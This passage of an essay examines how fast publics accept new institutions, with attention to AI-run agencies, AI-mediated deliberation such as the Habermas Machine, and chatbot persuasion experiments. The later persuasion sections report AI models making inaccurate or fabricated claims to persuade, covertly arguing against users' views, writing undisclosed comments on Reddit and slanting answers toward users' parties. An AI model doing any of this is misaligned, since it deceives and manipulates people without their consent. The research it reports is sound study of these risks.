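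These figures measure how long people took to agree about the welfare state, not how long they took to accept a new system of government, so they support a long minimum time less strongly than they seem to. In March 1990 East Germans voted by a large majority for parties that wanted unification, and in October the western political and economic system took effect in the east, less than a year after the Berlin Wall opened. The new institutions could collect taxes and hold elections while East and West Germans still disagreed about what the state should do.

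When East Germany adopted West Germany's institutions at reunification, West Germans had already lived under them for four decades, so East Germans could see how they worked and had relatives who could vouch for them. Few new institutions have this advantage, and an AI-run agency without a predecessor anywhere would not.

### Waiting for a new generation

Cohort replacement is the only one of the three processes whose speed follows from simple arithmetic. If adult life lasts 60 years and the population is stable, about 1.7% of adults are new each year. Suppose 70% of the people entering adulthood support a change and only 30% of those who die do. Opinion then moves by

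(70 − 30) / 60 ≈ 0.67 points a year

and a shift of 20 points takes 30 years. A gap of 40 points is unusually large, but gaps of about that size do occur. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, 70% of American millennials supported same-sex marriage in 2013, against 31% of people born between 1928 and 1945. With a gap of 10 points, the same shift would take 120 years.

Whether this arithmetic matters depends on how often living people change their minds for good. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) looked for lasting changes in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. Someone who gives a new answer in the second interview may have really changed their mind if they repeat it in the third, but probably hasn't if they go back to their first answer.

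For example, the survey asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of them kept the new answer in the third. About 129 would have kept it by chance if nobody had really changed their mind. That leaves evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and a rate of at most 5% on the rest. These rates are low, but cohort replacement is also slow. If 1% of people changed their minds every two years in the same direction, opinion would move by half a percentage point a year, three-quarters as fast as in the example above. Changes usually go in both directions and partly cancel out, so the low rates do suggest that public opinion on most questions changes mainly through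 cohort replacement.

*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and also finds that personal change is common but generally small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that surveys spanning a short period miss the changes that follow big transitions in people's lives. An AI takeoff that ended many people's careers would be such a transition, and their views might then be less settled than these surveys suggest.

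Same-sex marriage shows how much faster opinion can move when people change their minds. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that support among Americans rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, or about 1.7 points a year. Even with a 40-point gap between the generations, cohort replacement would have produced only 19 of those 48 points. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about a third of the change during part of this period to replacement. Support rose by 14 points between 2003 and 2013 even among Americans born between 1928 and 1945. In a survey that asked people why they had changed their minds, about a third said they knew someone who was gay.

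Views on legalising marijuana also shifted a lot in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey think this happened mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. They suggest that people were more willing to reconsider same-sex marriage because it was so prominent in politics. Similar shifts in opinion polls can therefore have different causes, and of these two, only the shift on marijuana would have had to wait for a new generation.

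### What longer lives would do

If AI-assisted medicine extended life to 150 years, as Amodei thinks possible, cohort replacement would slow. Adult life would last about 132 years, opinion in the example would move by 0.3 points a year, and a 20-point shift would take 66 years. These figures assume that the population's age structure has already adjusted to longer lives. In the first decades, people would keep reaching adulthood but hardly anyone would die. If average support started at 50%, the new adults alone would move it by about 0.33 points a year, half the present speed.

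Older people do change their minds. Danigelis (2007) analysed 25 American surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found that attitudes changed significantly among people over 60 as well as people under 40. Longer lives needn't affect this kind of change, so they would mainly delay changes that depend on younger generations replacing older ones. Longer lives might even help democracies, since N-IUSSP reports that support for democracy is weakest among young adults who can expect to die early.

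### Stockholm's congestion charge

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, Stockholm ran a trial that charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city. Each crossing cost about €2 at busy times, up to a maximum of €6 a day. Most residents didn't want the trial. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* recounts that the small Green party demanded it in return for supporting the national government, although the city's mayor had promised not to introduce such charges. The resulting row made the charge even less popular.

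Polls from before Stockholm's congestion charge trial differ on how much support it had. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts support at 43%. In TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, Jonas Eliasson, one of the scheme's designers, says only 34% expected to vote for permanent charges. Hamilton, in *Congestion Charges in Stockholm*, gives 20%. In the referendum that September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. On Eliasson's figures, support rose 19 points in under nine months, although the poll and the referendum didn't cover quite the same people.

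During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell by 22%. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009), in *The Stockholm congestion*, argue that journey times fell enough for the public to notice, and that this was pivotal in changing people's minds. After the trial ended, traffic returned almost to its old level. Voters therefore saw the city with the charge and then, for seven weeks before the vote, without it.

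Not everyone who had to pay Stockholm's congestion charge had agreed to it. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and when all the votes were added together, a majority opposed the charge. The new national government at first refused to bring it back, but did so in August 2007. T&E's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* argues that the people most affected had voted in favour. That describes the city's residents reasonably well, but it is less accurate for commuters who drove in from the suburbs. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that more than two-thirds of the population later came to support the charge.

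### Losing trust

Americans lost trust in their government almost as quickly during the Watergate scandal. In 1972, 53% of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys, trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. By late 1974, a few months after President Richard Nixon resigned, 36% did. Watergate can't explain the whole drop, because trust had been falling since the mid-1960s and the country was also in a recession.

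Trust recovered more slowly. After falling to 25% in 1980, it rose to 44% in 1984, taking four years to regain about as many points as it had lost in two. It passed its 1972 level again only after the attacks of September 2001, and had dropped below it by 2004. This suggests that trust can also rise quickly in an emergency, but that such gains don't last.

If an institution loses trust faster than it gains it, its worst moments matter more than its average performance. Suppose an AI-run benefits office gains 3 points of trust a year and loses 15 in a scandal. One scandal every five years would leave it no better trusted than when it opened. AI might let the office decide a hundred times as many cases, but unless it made fewer mistakes per case, the office would also have a hundred times as many chances of a scandal.

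Support for democracy as a whole seems to behave differently. Acemoglu and colleagues found that good years under democracy add to support while bad years don't reduce it. This is probably because people blame a bad year on the government in office. Kiley and Vaisey's analysis of the General Social Survey also supports this explanation. Of all the questions they studied, the one about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch showed the most lasting change, nearly all of it in the set of interviews that spanned the change of president in 2009. People had a new president to judge and may not have changed their view of the presidency at all.

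A young institution lacks this protection because the public has had little chance to distinguish it from the people who run it. The first scandal at a new agency may look like proof that the agency was a bad idea.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

The table shows how long opinion would take to move 20 points in each case at the observed speed. The Pew series on same-sex marriage comes from *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021).

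| Case | Change in points | Period | Time to move 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort replacement with a 40-point gap | 0.67 a year | calculated | 30 years |
| Same-sex marriage, Pew | +19 | 2001–2015 | 15 years |
| Same-sex marriage, Rosenfeld | +48 | 1988–2016 | 12 years |
| Trust in the US government | −17 | 1972–1974 | 2.4 years |
| Stockholm's charge, from 34% | +19 | January to September 2006 | 9 months |
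| Stockholm's charge, from 43% | +10 | January to September 2006 | 17 months |

The Stockholm charge was a specific policy, and someone could come to like it without changing any belief about who should govern or what the state is for. The East Germans had to revise a belief they had held since childhood, which shaped their views on many other questions. Support for democracy is a basic loyalty of this sort, and in both international studies it grew over years or decades.

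Acceptance also forms faster when people can see the benefits. Stockholm's drivers saw emptier roads as soon as the trial began, whereas the benefits of a pension reform or a rule to prevent banking crises may take decades to appear. Likewise, according to T&E, opposition to London's congestion charge was strongest before the charge began and largely disappeared once it proved effective. Edinburgh held a vote on a charge in 2005, before its residents had tried one, and about three-quarters voted against it.

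It is less clear how much reversibility matters. London introduced its congestion charge without a trial or a referendum and still won people over, so people don't seem to need the option of reversing a change before they can come to like it. That option may matter more for whether they tolerate the change at the start, and whether their later support counts as consent. Stockholm's voters could have ended their charge, so their vote to keep it expressed consent. People who come to like a system they can no longer remove have accepted it without being asked to agree to it.

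These differences don't explain the shift in opinion on same-sex marriage. The issue involved people's moral and religious beliefs, and most supporters gained no direct benefit, yet opinion changed twice as fast as it could have through younger generations replacing older ones. The issue's political prominence and personal contact with gay people probably contributed more to the shift than anything a government delivered.

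The comparison suggests that people who use an AI system that pays tax refunds in a day could accept it within about a year, if it works and a person can still correct its mistakes. They would probably take much longer to give an AI system a lasting role in making laws or judging criminal cases, because the benefits would be harder to see and the change would conflict with beliefs about who is fit to hold power.

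### Why past speeds are not a minimum

A past change that took 30 years might have been possible in less time, since hardly anyone may have been trying to change people's minds for part of that period. The 30 years is only an upper limit on the minimum time needed.

American attitudes to gay people are an example. Keleher and Smith report that between 1973 and 1991, 70% to 78% of Americans said sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. By 2004 the share had fallen to 57%. An observer in 1991 judging from the previous 18 years would have concluded that opinion on the subject barely moves. People's capacity to reconsider was presumably the same in both periods, so something else must have changed after 1991.

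The estimates for democracy have a similar limit. Acemoglu and colleagues classify each year as successful or unsuccessful, so their main results can't show whether an exceptionally good year wins more support than an ordinary successful one. If people respond to the number and size of the benefits they see, a decade of AI-driven growth might build as much support as several ordinary decades did, but if they respond to the number of years without a serious failure, faster growth would make little difference. The third premise of the argument for a minimum time depends on which of these is true, and the historical data don't settle it.

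The fast cases can also mislead. Few cities have introduced congestion charges against public opposition, and fewer have kept them, so researchers learn the most about places where the public came to accept them. Edinburgh dropped its plan after the vote, so its case can't show how long acceptance takes. An average that includes only successful reforms makes acceptance look faster and more certain than it is for a government deciding whether to try.

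## Whether AI can shorten public deliberation

When people can't try a change before deciding on it, as in Edinburgh, they have to discuss it first. AI seems well suited to speeding this up, because a language model can summarise thousands of comments in minutes. The time saved depends on which parts of deliberation are slow now.

### Nineteen months in Ireland

In 1983 Irish voters added an article to their constitution that banned abortion unless the mother's life was in danger. In 2016 a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people began considering whether to change it. According to Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2017), the members gathered facts and listened to medical, legal and ethical experts and to advocates before they voted.

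Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion. Members covered the current law and the facts in the first, and agreed the wording of the ballots and voted in the last (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). According to 98FM's *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*, 87% of members voted against keeping the constitutional article on abortion in full. The parliamentary committee that considered the assembly's report concluded that the article should be removed (Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*, 2017). In the referendum, 66.4% of voters agreed to let parliament legislate for abortion.

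| Stage | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly meets, from 15 October 2016 | 23 April 2017 | 190 |
| Assembly's report written and published | 29 June 2017 | 67 |
| Parliamentary committee reviews the report | 20 December 2017 | 174 |
| Legislation, campaign and referendum | 25 May 2018 | 156 |
| Total | | 587 |

If AI had written the assembly's report in a day, the process would have taken 521 days instead of 587, a saving of 11%. Meeting on ten consecutive days instead of over five weekends would have saved about 180 days without any AI, but members would not have had the weeks in between to think. More than half of the 587 days came after the report, while politicians and voters who hadn't been in the assembly made up their minds.

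### Which steps AI speeds up

Deliberation involves at least six kinds of work, and AI helps with them very unevenly:

- Learning the issue: AI can answer questions in plain language at any hour, but people still have to read and think.
- Hearing others: a summary can stand in for thousands of comments, though readers miss whatever it leaves out.
- Drafting: AI can write a proposal in seconds, so almost all of this time disappears.
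- Revising: AI can redraft just as fast, but only after people have read the draft and said what is wrong with it.
- Deciding: casting a vote already takes minutes. The wait beforehand is mostly for notice and campaigning.
- Being seen to have decided fairly: AI may make this slower, because somebody has to check its summaries against what people actually said.

AI that runs a discussion doesn't necessarily make it shorter. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls held in six middle-income countries. These polls record the opinions of a sample of the public before and after they discuss an issue. An AI-assisted platform managed the speaking queue, nudged quiet people and stepped in when someone was rude. Each participant still spent about ten hours on the poll over two days. The software reduced the need for human moderators, but participants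 spent about as long as they would have with them.

Better conversations also may not bring people closer to agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each of a set of divisive online conversations an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak. The assistant was not meant to change participants' views on policy, and those views did not change.

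### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to have AI find agreement dates from 2024. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they had built largely at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK and worked like this:

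1. Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. Members see the leading statements and rank them for themselves.
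5. Members write criticisms of the winner, and the system goes through the same steps to produce a revised version.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by assigning one person in each of 75 groups to mediate. They trained these mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine did somewhat better than these mediators, who were motivated amateurs rather than professionals.

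Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups converged similarly when a human mediator had written the better statement, which suggests that good mediation matters more than who provides it. Participants reported their views straight after the session, and the researchers didn't check later whether the shift had lasted.

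The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. A round on one question took about 15 minutes with the machine. If a human mediator had needed five minutes for each of the two drafts, the round would have taken about 25 minutes, so AI would have cut the time by 40%. A model a hundred times faster would save little more, because people spend nearly all of the remaining 15 minutes reading and writing. Low and colleagues call AI-mediated deliberation still "time-intensive for individual users", so they want AI agents to take over the users' part as well.

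In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK's population used the machine to discuss nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions were much shorter than the ten days Ireland's assembly spent on one question, but they left out the expert evidence that took up much of the Irish assembly, and no law depended on the outcome.

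### Tens of thousands of participants

AI could do more to increase the number of people who deliberate than to shorten the time each of them spends. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters, for a total of 111 mediations. A town would struggle to find 100 good mediators for one evening, but software could mediate at every table at once. However, the 2024 experiments only tested groups of up to five. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also warn that a statement thousands of people can endorse may have very little substance.

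Larger exercises so far have mostly asked less of participants. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, spent about a month submitting some 4,000 ideas for the area's future and casting more than a million votes on them. AI software from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the results. That was fast for so many people, but they reacted to short statements one at a time and didn't have to answer each other's arguments.

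In the Carnegie Endowment article *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that the technology for structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people already exists. Fort Collins, Colorado, for instance, used AI to process more than 4,000 long written responses about a disputed land-use question. Weinberg sees governments as the bottleneck because they lack staff who understand the tools, sound rules for buying them, the ability to audit them, and laws to govern them.

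Without audits, an error in a summary can go unnoticed. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put those 200 comments under a general heading such as "community impact", and officials would never learn of the problem. Weinberg therefore wants participants to check and correct summaries before decision-makers receive them, which would use up some of the time AI had saved. Weinberg has no figures for how often summaries contain such errors.

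Hiring the staff and agreeing on standards could take years, but a government has to do most of this only once because later consultations can use the same staff and rules. The shortage Weinberg describes would therefore delay the first AI-assisted reforms without setting a minimum time for later ones.

### The people who took no part

The Irish referendum had about 22,000 voters for every member of the assembly. Even if AI had let 50,000 people deliberate, more than 98% of the electorate would not have taken part. Deliberation by a small group saves time overall only if everyone else is willing to accept what the group decides.

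In 2018 Irish voters backed the change to abortion law that the assembly had set in motion. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments, on the definition of the family and on care, with 68% and 74% voting against, although a later citizens' assembly had recommended changes on both subjects. The government had altered that assembly's wording, so people weren't voting on exactly what it had proposed, but its involvement plainly didn't win them over. The 2018 result doesn't show that the first assembly persuaded many people either, since abortion had divided Ireland for decades and many voters must have already made up their minds.

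*Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (van Dijk and Lefevere 2023) used a survey experiment with about 3,000 Belgians to test how people who don't take part in a citizens' assembly react to it. Compared with when politicians decided alone, people expressed more support for the political system when the government fully adopted the assembly's recommendations, and less when it ignored them. AI makes consultation cheap, so a government that used to hold one assembly a year might hold 50. If it then acted on only five, the other 45 could lose it more goodwill than the five had earned.

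Using AI in public deliberation may itself discourage people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch 2025) reports a study in which 1,850 Germans read descriptions of deliberation where either people or AI did tasks such as moderating. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was smaller among people who thought AI was good for society.

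Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements and still endorsed them at high rates. Tessler and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones. So people's distrust may fade once they have used such a system, much as opposition to Stockholm's charge did. But non-participants haven't used it. If fairness matters as much to them as it did to Tyler's respondents, they might accept an assembly's decision because the process was fair, but fairness is harder to see when a model did the summarising.

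### Lasting groups or better discussion

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think this line of research starts from the wrong idea of democracy. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell points out that people outside a randomly chosen assembly haven't authorised it to decide for them and can't hold it to account afterwards. The assembly has probably disbanded before anyone can object to its conclusions. On this view, real democracy is a struggle over power and resources between organised groups such as parties, unions and social movements, and people accept losing because their side will still be there to compete again.

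Farrell's example is a programme that OpenAI announced in 2023 to fund experiments in democratic decisions about AI. The results would not bind the company, and he notes that the suggested questions avoided the subject of its profits. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the ten projects the programme funded and found that they shared several assumptions but rarely stated them.

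After long public consultation, American doctors, patients and donor families arrived at a new formula for deciding who gets a donated kidney, and most of them could accept it. Tessler and Evans's team say the process took 20 years and call that its one serious limitation. Farrell and Han put it at a decade, but they think the groups could compromise because circumstances kept bringing them together for so long. If so, an AI system that produced the same formula in an afternoon would have left out the long contact that made people accept it.

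ISAIAH is a coalition in Minnesota that brings together churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural organisers. It nearly split in 2022, when its members disagreed about the Supreme Court ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. It stayed together, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. Its organisers meet for four hours every other Monday. AI could prepare the agenda, but it couldn't build the same trust by attending in their place.

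The best reply is that assemblies needn't replace organised politics. Ireland's parties, campaigners and voters all had their say after the assembly finished. Organised groups could also use AI themselves. A union, for instance, could use it to help members settle their position before a negotiation, and Farrell and Han accept that the Habermas Machine might help there. Such groups don't always take years to form, as the opponents of data centres showed. But uniting people against a building is easier than getting them to share out losses, so the reply probably works better for simple decisions than for something like pension reform.

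### Whether a summary counts as deliberation

People who think legitimacy comes from deliberation hold that a majority is entitled to bind the minority partly because the two sides gave each other reasons and took them seriously. Pressly (2026) argues in a workshop draft, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, that collecting and analysing citizens' views by machine can't meet this standard, even over several rounds, because citizens never have to weigh one another's arguments themselves. This claim is about the right to decide, so a process could fail the standard and still be popular.

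Pressly spends most of the paper arguing against AI agents as partners in deliberation. An agent doesn't have to live under the law it argues for, and a citizen can close the app when the argument becomes annoying. Pressly also worries that people who get used to a patient, well-informed machine will lose patience with their neighbours. That could slow agreement on the next reform, even if AI sped up agreement on the current one.

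The Habermas Machine's design is a fairly good answer to the point about summaries. People write the opinions, criticise the drafts and can reject the result, so the machine only makes proposals. The drafts also expose people to views they wouldn't otherwise have met, and groups that read one another's opinions without a mediator came no closer together in their views. But the members of a group never speak to each other, and reading a compromise is less demanding than answering someone who disagrees with you. A process that used AI for the drafting and kept the face-to-face argument would meet most of Pressly's objection, but it would take nearly as long as before.

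Users who authorise AI delegates may have consented by doing so, but they haven't heard anyone's reasons or had to give their own, so on Pressly's standard they haven't deliberated. Someone on the losing side would have little reason to feel that anyone had listened to them.

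## Whether AI persuasion produces lasting acceptance

A government that finds deliberation too slow could use AI to argue its case to each citizen directly. That would speed up a reform only if most people changed their minds and didn't soon change them back. In experiments since 2025, chatbots have changed people's minds in a single conversation. The results give much less reason to expect that the change will last, or that many people would sit through such a conversation without pay.

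### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, agreement rose by about nine points on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement 41% more than a short message by the same model.

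In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten. About one respondent in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Americans may have moved less because most had probably made up their minds about Trump long before.

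AI is also more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions on British policies 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and included four world champions. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

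These effects faded considerably:

| Study | What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of AI's effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Preference between US presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on British policies | 10 months (median) | 14% |
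| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations | about 4.5 months | none detectable |

In the ten-month follow-up, which the researchers had not preregistered, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to almost nothing, so people don't seem to forget an AI's arguments any faster than a person's.

### Why the models persuade, and what it does to accuracy

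The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best and moved opinion 27% further than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

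Special training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small model, which could run on a laptop, from about six points to nine. Size mattered less, and the researchers estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the leading ones would gain only about three points. More capable AI may therefore not be much more persuasive, although developers could find better training methods.

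About 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but one of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o, fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to pack in facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

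The contest with human experts supports this explanation. AI wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims.

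### A ten-point conversation

If a conversation makes someone 10 points more favourable to a new institution on a 100-point scale, and 40% of that shift lasts a month, the person is then still 4 points more favourable than before the conversation. These figures are illustrative but close to the results for British policies.

Repeating the conversation every month might help. If people kept 40% of their total shift from each month to the next, they would approach a level of

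4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 points

just before each new conversation, however many years the campaign went on. If the campaign then stopped, 2.7 points would be left a month later.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the actual effects faded more slowly over time. At a loss of 60% a month, the effect would have been too small to measure after ten months, but 14% of it remained. If that 14% is permanent and the effects of separate conversations add up, twelve conversations would produce a lasting shift of almost 17 points. But the effects may not add up, because someone who has heard the main arguments has less to learn from hearing them again. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

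In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The subject may not have come up often, so the experiment isn't a clean test of repetition. It is better evidence of how much a company or government could achieve by secretly adjusting a chatbot that people already use, which seems to be very little.

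Reaching people is harder than persuading them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, sent over 3 million text messages for the 2026 elections and got about 35,000 conversations with voters. If every message went to a different person and every conversation left a lasting shift of 4 points, the average recipient moved by less than 0.05 points. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is the main bottleneck. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help campaigns, but it wouldn't let them win over a whole country in a few months.

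In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the laboratory results haven't carried over to the real world at all. The American midterm elections fit this view only loosely. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that more than $187 million was spent on AI-generated advertisements, mostly by Republicans, before an election that the Democrats won easily. But these were advertisements rather than conversations, and the Republicans might have done even worse without them. Campaigns have also only just started using AI to talk to voters, so it is early to conclude that it doesn't work.

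Opponents of an institution can use AI as well. Suppose 40% of the public have the ten-point conversation, and the same people also talk to an opposing AI that moves them 8 points the other way. If 40% of the net effect lasts, average opinion shifts by

0.4 × (10 − 8) × 0.4 = 0.32 points

which a survey would struggle to detect. The more persuasive AI might simply be the one with the truth on its side, but the evidence for that is mixed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across experiments with 3,996 Americans, it raised and lowered belief about equally well on average. Later corrections did reverse the effect of the misleading conversations, so a persuader who deceives the public can't count on keeping its support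 while others are free to reply.

Chatbots may also give people answers that favour their own side. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of past chats on and off. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. If assistants treat institutions as they treat parties, people who distrust a new agency will get answers slightly more sympathetic to that view. A government that controlled the main chatbots could prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also bias a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

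### From agreeing with a policy to trusting an institution

Most of these experiments measured what people thought about a policy or a candidate. A new institution also needs what Easton called diffuse support, which lasts even when people dislike particular decisions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI persuade people to sign real petitions, and asked how participants felt about the organisation behind each one. In one experiment, support for the organisation was 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the control group. But these were campaigning organisations with no authority over the participants, and the participants had no time to become disappointed with them.

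In a better test, researchers would use an AI to persuade some people to trust a new benefits office, wait until the office made a mistake with their claims, and compare them with claimants who had not talked to the AI. The persuaded group might be more forgiving if the AI had told them that the office would make errors at first and how to appeal, but angrier if it had told them that the office would work perfectly. Acemoglu and colleagues found that support for democracy grows when it performs well, which suggests that, in the long run, the office's record would matter more than what people had been told about it.

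Persuasion could still save time if it only had to win one decision. A government could campaign in the last weeks before a referendum, and the law would stay in force after opinion drifted back. A small shift in opinion could have changed the result of Austria's vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but not of Edinburgh's vote on a congestion charge. After the vote, the new institution would have to earn support by performing well, as Stockholm's congestion charge did. If it performed badly, or took years to show any benefit, it would depend on the acceptance of people who had agreed with it for only a few weeks.

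AI can also get people to act. In the two petition experiments, it raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, counting only those who entered their name and email address on a separate website. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinion most did not win the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

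In the same study, AI changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who already had. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use AI to secure compliance. A tax office, for example, needs money from people who object to the tax, and AI changed behaviour least among people who didn't already agree. This kind of persuasion may be more useful for organising supporters, and an institution's opponents could use it that way too.

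### How people react when they find out

Telling people they are talking to an AI makes almost no difference to how much it persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that represented a campaign. Opinion moved by 12.6 points when the chatbot had no label and 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. Nearly everyone had recognised it as an AI anyway. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that labelling also made no difference in a study of 1,601 Americans who read arguments.

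People reacted much more strongly to learning the chatbot's purpose. A third group saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide what it was doing. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A government that used such methods to promote a new agency could therefore lose goodwill if the public found out, even among people who agreed with its arguments. But these participants saw the instructions before they started, and people who found out months later might react differently.

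In a study of 2,500 people who wrote about social issues with the help of a biased AI, warnings about the bias didn't reduce its influence, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found, as its title indicates, that AI persuades less when people see it as politically biased. Perhaps a general warning isn't enough, and people resist only once they know which side the AI is on.

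The best-known case of covert AI persuasion caused an outcry. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the AI's tactics, calls it a discontinued experiment. The forum's moderators had objected that it was unauthorised. Their complaint was partly about research on people who hadn't agreed to take part, so it doesn't show how much they minded the AI itself. But a government that covertly persuaded its citizens could face the same complaint about consent.

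### Consent obtained by manipulation

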